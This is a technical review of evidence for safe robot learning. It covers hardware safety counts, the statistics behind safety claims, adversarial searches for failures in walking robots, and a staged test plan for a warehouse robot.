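In total, SLAC had 5 unsafe events in 200 minutes, compared with 45 for SERL and 130 for RLPD. Among these studies, this is the best hardware evidence that learned skills can make training safer. A policy trained entirely in simulation succeeded in only 8 of 40 attempts, so the skills transferred much better than a complete policy did.

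Several things weaken the comparison. Hu and colleagues report only one count per method and task, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also did not test skills trained without the safety penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from using skills. SERL never learned any of the tasks, so its movements were still unskilled at the end of each session.

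Four of SLAC's five unsafe events happened in the task with an obstacle, a rubbish bin that was missing from the simulation. The network that carries out a skill receives no information about the bin, so once the policy has chosen a skill, nothing steers the robot around it for the next five seconds. That probably explains at least some of these events. SSkP has the same weakness, but over a much shorter time.

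### Discovering skills on the robot itself

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) presents URSA, a method that learned many ways of walking from five hours of data collected on a real Unitree A1, without a simulator. A skill here is a description of average behaviour, such as the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The policy learns to maximise reward while matching the chosen description. Training takes place mostly inside a learned model of the robot's motion, which reduces the number of real steps needed.

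URSA also trains a cost critic, C(s, z), which predicts the total future cost of using skill z from state s. URSA trains each skill to keep this total at or below zero. In the main experiment, the cost of each step is 0.7 − u, where u is a score for how upright the robot is.

This definition has a loophole, because upright steps have a negative cost that can cancel the cost of a fall. Suppose u is 1 when the robot stands straight and 0 when it lies on its side. A skill that keeps the robot upright 90% of the time and on its side 10% of the time has an average cost of 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.7 = −0.2, which satisfies the constraint (ignoring the discount on later steps). In a second experiment, where the robot followed speed commands, Grillotti and colleagues used a cost that can't fall below zero. This closes the loophole, because only a skill that never enters an unsafe state can have a total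 cost of zero.

The hardware tests measured how well the robot coped with a disabled joint or leg. In each test, it tried eight skills and kept the one that worked best. URSA beat the alternatives in three of five kinds of damage, based on two runs. This is a good reason to want a varied set of skills, but it concerns performance after training. The paper does not report how often the robot fell during the five hours, so it provides no evidence that the safety constraint worked.

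### What counts as an unsafe event

| Method | Robot | Training on the robot | Unsafe event | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | Surgical arm | Three runs per method | Touching an obstacle | Ratio of successes to violations |
| SEVI | Franka arm | Three 3-hour sessions per method | Excessive force, entering a forbidden area or another labelled failure | 15 per session |
| Real-DRL | Unitree A1 | 5 minutes | Speed or height outside its range | Plots and videos |
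| SLAC | Tiago | 50 minutes per task | Not precisely defined | 0 to 4 per task |
| URSA | Unitree A1 | 5 hours | Leaning too far | No count |

SLAC had 1.5 unsafe events per hour and SEVI had 5, but this does not show that SLAC is safer, because the tasks and the definitions of an unsafe event differed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, SERL's count over 50 minutes ranged from 6 to 22 depending only on the task.

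The counts also depend on what else was protecting the robot. In the surgical-arm experiment, an attempt ended as soon as the robot touched an obstacle, so a bad policy could not keep pushing. A person had to return the A1 to its training area whenever it walked out while training with URSA. In Real-DRL, the teacher prevented harm that the learner might have caused. The teacher is part of the method, so the results can fairly include its help as long as it stays on after training. *SEVI* describes unsafe interactions as ones that can require intervention, but does not report how often a person intervened or whether a force limit stopped the arm. None of the five papers separately counts the accidents that a person or an emergency stop prevented.

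Counting interventions could change how two methods compare. If each has five collisions in an hour, but a supervisor stopped one of the robots just before 20 more, that robot is far more dangerous to leave alone. A useful record would list collisions, takeovers by a backup controller and rescues by a person separately, along with the hours of training.

A count of unsafe events should include deliberate failures too. Besides the failures used to train its critic, SEVI needed 50 failed runs to set its thresholds. It had 41 fewer unsafe events per session than SERL, which needs no such data. If each failed run involved an unsafe event, those 50 alone outnumber the events avoided in the first session. But the researchers set the thresholds only once, so SEVI has fewer unsafe events in total if training continues or later sessions use the same critic. Planned failures can also be gentler than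 accidental ones.

### Has a predictor of skill risk run on a real robot?

None of these five studies tested SSkP's main idea, which is to predict the risk of several skills and carry out one with a low predicted risk. URSA came closest, because its cost critic takes the same inputs as SSkP's risk predictor and learned from data collected on a real robot. But URSA uses the prediction only to train the policy that performs the skills. When the robot needs a new skill during training, URSA samples one at random near those it has already collected, without comparing the predicted costs of different skills or rejecting any.

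SLAC has no risk predictor because it relies on its skills already being fairly safe. The critics in Recovery RL and SEVI block risky choices on real hardware, but they evaluate only one action at a time. Their success makes it plausible that a similar critic could evaluate skills, but doesn't show that it would work, because predicting risk over a five-second skill means accounting for much more that could go wrong than predicting it over a tenth of a second.

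The main obstacle to such a test would be having too few failures to learn from, as it was for SSkP in simulation. Across its four tasks, SLAC's robot had time to run about 2,400 skills and had five unsafe events, far too few to teach a network which skills are dangerous. Researchers could cause more failures on purpose, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did, but this would wear the robot. They could instead collect failures in simulation, but would then have to accept the sim-to-real gap.

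## How many real trials are needed to support a safety claim?

Most of the hardware studies ran each controller about ten times per condition. Ten runs can expose a bad controller, but supporting a claim that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The calculation behind that figure relies on assumptions that robot trials often violate.

### What ten runs can show

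If a controller fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the outcome of one run does not affect the others, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing ten runs safely, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Ten safe runs out of ten therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 26%. Here, 95% confidence means that limits calculated this way fall below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time.

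When some runs fail, the same reasoning gives a range for the robot's true safe rate. If seven out of ten runs are safe, the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93%. At a true rate of 35%, there would be a 2.5% chance of seven or more safe runs, and at 93%, there would be the same chance of seven or fewer.

With intervals this wide, the Go2 results cannot show whether the gameplay filter, which was safe in 8 of 10 runs, is safer than the maker's controller, which was safe in 7 of 10. Two controllers that are both safe 75% of the time would get different scores in about four out of five such comparisons.

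A few trials can be enough to detect a large difference in safety. In the rope trials on the Spirit S40, ten runs per controller were enough to show that the gameplay filter helped, but far too few to show that it was better than the critic filter. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if two controllers are equally safe. That chance is 0.3% for the gameplay filter against no filter (7 of 10 against 0 of 10), but 37% for the gameplay filter against the critic filter (7 of 10 against 4 of 10).

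Estimating a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs in the worst case, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands. In one example from the review, a policy led by 18 points after twenty runs per policy, but there was still a more than one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy was better.

### The rule of three

To find how many safe runs a claim needs, set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for n:

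(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

| Runs, all safe | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
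| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) applies the rule to a pilot project with 300 incident-free runs, which support an upper limit of about 1 incident in 100 runs, but not a much lower one. For very rare failures, it recommends adding engineering analysis and other evidence.

A controller also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. It will complete 3,000 runs without a failure only 5% of the time if its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and 74% of the time if the rate is 1 in 10,000. A team can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test, since 4,700 runs with at most one failure, or 6,300 with at most two, support the same claim. The team has to choose the plan beforehand, because extending the test only after a failure gives the controller a second chance to pass.

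### From runs to hours

A failure rate per run means little without the length of the run. If a run lasts 30 seconds, a robot working an eight-hour day completes 960 of them, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 amounts to about one failure a day.

The hazard rate λ, the expected number of failures per hour, is a more useful measure for continuous work. If λ is constant, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the rule of three becomes t ≈ 3/λ. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 hours, a robot must run for 30,000 hours without failing. That takes about three and a half years for one robot running day and night, or four months for ten robots. By the same formula, the S40's ten crossings of irregular terrain without a fall, about seven minutes of walking, rule out only rates above 26 falls an hour.

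*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, is the classic estimate of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support a safety claim. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

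### What breaks the formulas

Tugs within one run are not independent trials, because they share a floor, a battery and a person holding the rope. A standard correction divides the number of tugs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tugs per run and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same run. The S40 received 56 tugs in ten runs with the gameplay filter. Nobody has measured ρ for these trials, but if it were 0.3, the 56 tugs would carry about as much information as 24 independent ones.

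Testing a single robot causes a similar problem. Suppose one robot in ten is built with a weak motor that makes it fall. A team that tests one robot has a 90% chance of missing the fault, even if it runs that robot 3,000 times. To have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty robot, it would need to test 29. The same applies to floors, operators and weather, so the tests have to sample the whole operational design domain.

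When a team tunes a controller on the test conditions, the version it selects looks better than it is. Suppose a team runs 20 versions ten times each, and every version is safe in 80% of runs. There is about a 90% chance that at least one version will be safe in all ten of its runs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) uses a simulated robot hand to show that choosing the best of several policies requires a statistical correction. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version in new runs.

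Stopping when the results look good has much the same effect. A robot that fails one run in five takes, on average, about 42 runs to produce ten safe ones in a row. If the team stops there and reports only the streak, the robot appears to have a perfect record. Even a tester who reports every run can get too many false positives by checking repeatedly for a significant result. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) took a standard test designed for a fixed number of trials, applied it after each new trial, and found that its false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit.

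Changing the software between trials resets the count. If a team completes 600 clean runs with each of five versions, only the 600 with the version it will release count. They support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.5%, not the 0.1% that all 3,000 runs would support. Pooling the runs requires arguing that the changes could not have made the robot less safe, which is hard when a neural network has been retrained.

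### One policy or the method that produced it?

A company that releases only one frozen policy can support its safety claim with many trials of that policy. A claim about the training method also needs many training runs, as it does in simulated benchmarks.

Suppose a method's policies fail 10% of the time on average, but the rate varies between policies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A thousand trials of one policy estimate that policy's failure rate with a standard error of about 1 point. The same trials estimate the method's average failure rate with a standard error of about 5 points, nearly all of it because a single training run can produce a policy that is better or worse than average. Running 100 trials on each of ten policies instead reduces this error to 1.8 points.

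SEVI's 150 final attempts per method came from only three trained policies, so they have the same limitation. A team that plans to retrain its robot every month needs evidence about the training method as well as the current policy.

### Stopping early without spoiling the test

Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. One kind works like a series of bets. In each round, the evaluator runs the old and new controllers once each and updates a score X, which starts at 1. If only the new controller is safe, X is multiplied by 1.5, and if only the old one is safe, it is multiplied by 0.5. Otherwise X stays the same.

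If the new controller is no better than the old one, X does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare the new controller better when X reaches 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) developed a version called N-SCORE that adjusts the size of each bet using earlier results. They replayed the results of 500 hardware runs across five robot-arm tasks. With pass-or-fail scores, the sequential methods they tested needed 16–25% fewer runs. Giving partial credit for unfinished tasks increased the reduction to about 45%. Graded scores can be misleading for safety, though, because a controller that keeps a larger average distance from obstacles may still hit them more often.

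The 2025 study's method, STEP, handles only pass-or-fail results and requires setting a maximum number of trials in advance, but it usually needs fewer trials than other sequential methods, up to 32% fewer. In a towel-folding test where one policy succeeded 92% of the time and the other 56%, STEP needed 19 to 23 runs per policy instead of 50, depending on the maximum. In another test, with success rates of 76% and 68%, 100 runs per policy were not enough to establish which was better. Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling a gap that size would require setting the maximum at about 500 runs per policy, roughly ten times the usual number in robotics.

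Ranking several policies takes more trials because every pair is a separate comparison. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tests a ranking method on recorded hardware trials. The method gives more trials to the policies that are hardest to tell apart and reuses the error allowance from settled comparisons. It needed up to 50% fewer trials than a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Good advance predictions helped only slightly. On one towel-folding task, a learned video model that predicted the rankings well reduced the total from 204 trials to 195.

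All three methods assume independent trials under unchanging conditions, and the rule of three still applies to them. If a test certifies a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 after fewer than 2,995 clean runs, a robot with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass more than 5% of the time. Sequential testing can reject a bad controller early, but it still needs at least 2,995 clean runs to approve a very safe one at this standard.

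### Adding simulated runs to real ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. The team first recreates each real trial in the simulator, with the same objects in the same places, and then runs many more simulations. The estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

If a controller succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs, but real success is 12 percentage points lower than simulated success in the paired trials, the estimated real success rate is 78%. The paired trials therefore correct for the simulator's bias. A few pairs are enough if the simulated and real robots succeed and fail in the same situations, because the differences between their results then vary little.

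In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding simulations reduces the number of real trials needed, using a real arm that picked up about 120 different objects. With 60 paired trials and up to 700 extra simulations, the method needed about 25% fewer real trials for one policy, whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and just over 20% fewer for a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59. When they restricted the second policy's test to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the method no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. The method assumes that the team picks the real trials at random from the same range of situations as the simulations.

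Savings of this size help measure ordinary success rates, but not rare failures. Suppose the simulator and the robot agree in all 60 paired trials. By the rule of three, the robot could still fail in about 5% of situations where the simulator predicts success. Running more simulations would not lower that figure.

Pairing is also difficult for a walking robot, because nobody can reproduce a kick exactly in a simulator. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids pairing by again using bets. It uses a collection of simulators to set the size of each bet on the next real result, and only real results change the score. Bad simulators lead to poor bets and wide intervals, but the intervals remain valid if the real trials are independent. Compared with nine other methods, the intervals were on average 10% narrower with up to ten trials and 32% narrower with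 up to thirty. One test used a Go2 struck by a swinging pendulum, but it measured how far the robot moved and turned, not how often it fell.

A team could also rely on simulation alone and add an allowance for its errors, as Vincent and colleagues do in their bounds. If the simulated failure rate is below 0.1% and the sim-to-real gap can add at most 1 percentage point, the real rate is below 1.1%. The only real trials needed are those that justify the allowance, but the allowance makes up most of that 1.1%. Checking it to within a tenth of a percentage point would again require the 3,000 trials.

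### Bounds from past failures and training data

Conformal prediction uses recorded failures to set the threshold of a warning system. Suppose the system gives each situation a danger score, and a team has scores from 19 failures. The team sets the alarm to sound at any score equal to or above the lowest of the 19. If the next failure comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it scores below all the others and triggers no alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20.

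If the controller fails in 2% of runs and the alarm misses at most 5% of those failures, then failures without a warning occur in at most 0.1% of runs. Collecting 19 failures at the 2% rate takes about 950 runs, roughly a third of the number needed to support the same 0.1% limit under the rule of three. But the 5% miss rate is an average over many possible sets of 19 failures, so it is weaker than a 95% confidence limit for one particular alarm. The robot also has to respond safely when the alarm sounds.

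Responding to the alarm can undermine the guarantee, because it takes the robot into situations unlike those in the recordings. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) partly addresses this by having the robot steer back towards previously recorded safe behaviour when an alarm sounds. Over 500 runs per setting, the error rate came close to the target. With the alternative responses, stricter alarms did not reduce errors much, probably because those responses led to unfamiliar situations.

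Generalization bounds, such as the one in Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, let a team use the same trials to choose a policy and to support a safety claim about it. In the simplest version, a team tests K policies in N randomly chosen environments. With 95% confidence, every policy's true failure rate is at most its observed rate plus √(ln(20K)/(2N)). For 1,000 environments, the margin is 3.9 percentage points with one policy and 6.2 with 100. The team doesn't need a separate final test, but it must fix the list of policies before the trials, and these margins are far too wide to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

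### Keeping a guarantee through software updates

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that tests a new policy on recordings of the old one before the new policy controls the machine. Dejavu gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce, then uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's average cost. If the limit is within budget, the new policy replaces the old one.

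To cover an unlimited number of updates, Dejavu divides a fixed error allowance into shrinking shares (a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on) that add up to the whole allowance. It passes unused shares on to later tests. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, including the first one, was at most 10%.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks with 20 training runs each, using deliberately optimistic training simulators. It kept its guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method with a similar safety test also stayed safe but hardly improved its policy. Dejavu's data budget for the two robot tasks was 10 million steps, which would take about 56 hours on a robot that acts 50 times a second.

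The two policies have to be very similar. If the new policy is just 2% more likely to choose each recorded action, a 500-step run gets a weight of about 20,000, and a single run can dominate the average. The old policy must also choose its actions partly at random, or the recordings will not include actions that only the new policy would take. The guarantee also assumes that runs are independent and the machine does not change, so a worn joint could invalidate it even if the software stayed the same.

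## Can a deliberate search for failures replace large numbers of trials?

Random trials are inefficient for finding rare failures, because a good controller passes almost all of them. Engineers can instead use an optimiser to search for realistic conditions under which a finished controller fails. One failure found this way can disprove a claim of robust safety. But a search that finds nothing doesn't measure the failure rate, so it can't replace the 3,000 clean runs that support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000.

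### A robust robot that fell on flat ground

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for failures in the walking controllers of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Earlier work on legged robots had attacked only a simplified walker in simulation. One of the ANYmal controllers had run in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots underground, and rarely failed in the field.

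The search trained a second neural network, the adversary, while the controller stayed fixed. At every step, the adversary received the same readings as the controller and could alter three things:

- the walking command, by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and about 29 degrees per second of turning
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3 degrees about each axis
- the force on each foot, by up to 15 newtons along each axis

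Shi and colleagues based these limits on experience in the field, because they would learn nothing useful from a fall caused by an unrealistically large force. In motion-capture measurements, the orientation estimate had drifted by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, and such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. The researchers left out joint-angle errors because modern joint sensors are very accurate.

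They also kept the changes smooth, because an unrestricted adversary tends to flip between the two extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, and training penalised networks that reacted sharply to small changes in their input.

The adversary lost a point for each step the robot stayed up and earned points for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors. Rewarding the adversary for lowering the controller's own reward did not work. Walking badly reduced that reward more than falling did, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly instead of making it fall.

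In simulation, a combination of altered commands and orientation errors made the Subterranean Challenge controller fall on flat ground. No single type of disturbance made it fall within the limits, but any two types together did. Tests that varied one factor at a time would have missed this weakness.

Shi and colleagues then ran the attack on the real robot, without the foot forces, which they could not reproduce accurately. In both simulation and reality, the robot kept its balance with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees but lost it with errors of up to 3 degrees. They stopped the real test just before the fall to protect the hardware, and they give no trial count. The matching threshold is good evidence that the weakness is real, but it doesn't show how reliably the attack works.

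On a simpler controller, four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials, while a learned adversary with the same force limits made the robot fall every time. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a fall support a failure rate below 0.3%. That limit is correct for random pushes, but the robot could still fall every time under the worst ones.

People did not do much better than random pushes. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to try to topple the simulated robot using joysticks, and three succeeded. The fastest took four seconds on average to topple it, while an adversary with similarly limited information and reaction speed took 1.4 seconds.

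### Attack, repair and attack again

A team that finds a weakness can retrain the controller on it and search again. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this cycle in simulation with the simpler controller:

1. The robot walked forward at 0.4 m/s. The first adversary could push it forwards, backwards and to one side, but not to the other side. It made the robot fall.
2. The researchers retrained the controller with these attacks included.
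3. They trained a new adversary that could push to either side. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes towards the side that the first adversary could not use.

The restriction on the first adversary practically guaranteed this result. A second experiment is more informative because it instead restricted the controller's training, to pushes within 45 degrees of its front-to-back line. This left the controller weak against sideways pushes in both directions, but the first adversary used against it exploited only pushes to the left. After retraining, the controller resisted those, but a second adversary found its remaining weakness to pushes to the right. A second round of retraining improved its resistance on both sides.

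So even a successful search missed half of a weakness that the researchers had planted. They acknowledge that each search tends to settle on one attack, and that repeated searches are not guaranteed to find every attack. Changing the adversary's reward did reveal other failures, such as the body hitting a front leg and a knee motor exceeding its limit.

The Subterranean Challenge controller was more robust after the same cycle. Shi and colleagues retrained it with the adversary present in 5% of simulated runs, and new adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also stayed up, even though an operator disturbed it further during the test. The controller's accuracy in following speed commands hardly changed, so it did not gain this robustness by walking more cautiously. But the second search used the same method as the first and may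 have missed the same kinds of failure.

### How strong was the search?

The rule of three does not apply to a search that finds no failures, because the search does not draw its tests at random from the conditions of use. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Researchers can measure that chance on systems whose failures are already known. For the five-variable car described earlier, the learned opponent failed to beat the controller in 12% of the states from which the exact opponent beats it.

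A walking robot has no exact opponent, but researchers can compare several learned ones. Nguyen and colleagues did this for their gameplay filter, which simulates a match against an opponent before allowing an action. They trained a new opponent against each of four finished controllers, then tested every controller against every opponent in 1,000 simulated games per pairing, using the same starting states for each pairing. The table gives the share of games without a failure.

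| Controller | Opponent trained against it | Opponent trained against the gameplay filter | Random disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 3% | 3% | 84–89% |
| Critic filter | 44% | 10% | 86% |
| Fallback policy alone | 37% | 17% | 85–88% |
| Hand-written gait, no filter | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The critic filter's opponent was weak, so testing each filter only against its own opponent would have made the critic filter look far safer than the gameplay filter. The critic filter survived 44% of games against its own opponent but only 10% against the gameplay filter's. The gameplay filter survived 45% against the critic filter's opponent and 3% against its own. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gameplay filter was hard to beat, so its opponent had to learn attacks that also work on other controllers.

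The figures show that a good score can come from a poor search, so a tester should report each controller's worst result against all available opponents. They don't show which filter is safer, because the two scored about the same against the other three opponents and a better search might push the critic filter below 10%.

### Testing with the training opponent

Reusing the opponent from adversarial training as the final test would be circular, because the controller has already practised against it. The simulated trials of Oh and colleagues' barrier filter had this flaw. Testing against a leaderboard of past opponents would not remove the flaw, because they all come from the same training process.

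In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched in simulation for small, plausible changes to a plug's shape that would stop a robot arm from inserting it. They printed two of these shapes and tried each 40 times with a real arm. The arm inserted the ordinary plug in 90% of trials but the altered ones in only 22.5% and 55%, close to the simulated rates of 25% and 45%.

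Retraining in simulation raised the real-world success rates to 90% and 82.5%. However, Goel and colleagues retrained a separate policy for each shape, and they report real-world results for each policy only on its own shape and the ordinary plug. The retraining clearly fixed the failure they had found, but it is unknown whether the arm would do better with a third odd shape.

The usual reply is to test the controller against independent adversaries, which the team trains after freezing the controller and never uses to improve it. If the team does retrain the controller on a failure, it needs a new search, just as it needs new trials after choosing the best of several versions.

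Nguyen and colleagues' stress test was only partly independent. Its opponents were new, but they came from the same research group and attacked within the disturbance bound used in training. A second team with a different simulator and its own ideas about what might go wrong would be less likely to miss the same failures. Testers can also add cases that no optimiser chose. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the range of conditions when the hardest cases expose nothing, since nobody knows in advance where the failures are.

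### Do simulated failures happen on real machines?

A search can exploit an error in the simulator as easily as a weakness in the controller. The risk is high for falls, which simulators reproduce poorly. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes how to adjust a simulator to match recordings of a real robot, but reports that this matching is unreliable for falls. An unstable robot can fall in many ways, and its controller acts erratically because its training included few unrecoverable states. However, a search only needs the simulator to predict how a fall begins, which may be easier than predicting the rest.

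Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, used real tests to correct the simulator during the search. They looked for combinations of forward, sideways and turning speed that a Unitree Go2 robot would follow badly. The method started with 2,000 simulated runs and ten random tests on the real robot. It then chose 20 more real tests in batches of five, favouring combinations likely to fail and unlike those already tried.

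About 60% of the new method's real tests were failures, compared with 50% for an earlier search method. That difference is small for an experiment that the researchers ran only twice. The new method's advantage was clearer for severe failures, which made up 20% of its tests and none of the earlier method's.

But a "failure" here meant a large error in following the commanded speed. According to the paper's appendix, the failures happened when the robot got close to the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. Stopping was the safe response. The simulated robot also ran a different controller from the real one. The experiment therefore shows that a rough simulation can guide real tests, but not that the search can find real falls.

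In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to alter photographs of a robot arm's workspace, then measured how unfamiliar the altered images were to the robot's policy. From this they predicted success rates under twelve changed conditions and checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The predictions are accurate enough to find the worst conditions like this one, but far too coarse to measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

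*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) examines failures closer to the ordinary sense of safety. A video model predicted that a robot told to grab a red block quickly would touch a person's hand, and that a robot told to close a laptop would shut it on a pair of scissors. When the researchers staged these scenes with real props, they saw the same unsafe behaviour.

Simulation is less certain to predict how many failures a real robot will have than what kinds. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a tool that searches for failures in robot policies, fits an equation to the boundary between success and failure in simulation. It leaves open whether that boundary holds precisely or only roughly on a real robot.

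### From failures to a failure rate

Shi and colleagues' adversary could use any smooth disturbance within its limits, however unlikely. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. If a run contains disturbances x₁ to x_T, the search tries to

maximise log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), provided that the run ends in failure

where p is the probability of each disturbance in normal use, given what came before. Suppose a robot falls after one violent push that occurs in 1 run in 10,000. It also falls after three independent milder events, each of which occurs in 1 run in 10. The three events coincide in 1 run in 1,000, so the search would prefer that failure.

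The method is well established for vehicles. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how Lee and colleagues used it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, looking for the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision. Koren and colleagues later searched for pedestrian movements that could make a self-driving car crash.

It makes sense to fix the most likely failure first, but the failure rate also includes every other failure. A thousand different failures that each occur in one run in a million add up to one failure in 1,000 runs.

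Importance sampling can estimate the total. The tester deliberately makes dangerous conditions more common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

failure rate ≈ (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N) / N, with w = p/q

Here f is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the run's conditions in normal use, and q is their probability in the test.

Suppose the floor is wet in 1 run in 1,000, and a tester makes it wet in half of 1,000 simulated runs. Each wet run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each dry run 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the robot falls in 100 of the 500 wet runs and in none of the dry ones, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If the robot never falls on dry floors, the standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need about 500,000 runs to match that precision.

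The estimate depends heavily on the condition about dry floors. By the rule of three, 500 dry runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, 30 times the estimate. A single fall on a dry floor would have raised the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. Importance sampling saves runs only if the tester already knows where nearly all the failures are.

Adaptive versions learn this as they run, but they can miss a failure region entirely. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions. One existing method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate, while the paper's own method, which samples more widely, was better at finding it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also combines importance sampling with exploration, to certify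 the probability of failure from a chosen set of starting states.

The weights must also come from real frequencies. If floors are wet in 1 run in 100, the robot in the example fails once in 500 runs, even though the simulated results are the same. A building manager could measure how often a floor is wet, but nobody has measured how often ANYmal's orientation errors and speed commands combine in the sequence that topples it. Shi and colleagues' attack therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

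## What evidence would justify using such a controller around people?

Proofs, simulations, laboratory trials and failure searches each leave out something that matters when people are nearby, so a developer has to combine them. It makes sense to start with the tests that endanger nobody. Each stage needs a claim that could turn out to be false, a test of that claim, and a stopping rule fixed in advance.

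### A warehouse robot in six stages

Suppose a company wants a four-legged robot to inspect shelves in a warehouse where only trained staff work. The robot walks at up to 1 m/s. A gameplay filter, whose fallback policy was trained against a simulated opponent, keeps it from falling. A separate laser scanner with conventional software triggers a stop when someone comes too close. The programme below would suit this robot. The programme's numbers are illustrative, and no regulator prescribes them.

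| Stage | Claim | Test | Stop and go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditions and hazards | Every foreseeable hazard has a limit or a protective measure | Warehouse staff and an outside engineer walk the route and try to add hazards | They find one that the list leaves out |
| 2. Simulator check | The simulator predicts real tilting, slipping and falls | Compare it with logged walks and pushes that nobody used to adjust it | The robot fell where the simulator predicts a recovery |
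| 3. Hardware in the loop | The fallback starts within 0.6 seconds, even after a fault | Connect the robot's own computer to a simulated body, then delay, freeze and drop sensor readings | It misses the deadline once |
| 4. Guarded laboratory | The robot falls in under 1% of runs and never hits a person | 300 runs on several robots, with machine-made pushes and dummies instead of people | It falls under a permitted push or hits a dummy |
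| 5. Supervised pilot | It falls less than once in 1,000 hours, and people are rarely close when it moves | 3,000 hours in the warehouse, with a trained supervisor for each robot | It falls or touches anyone |
| 6. Monitored use | The rates from the pilot still hold | Automatic logs from every robot | It injures someone, or the fleet has five falls in a month |

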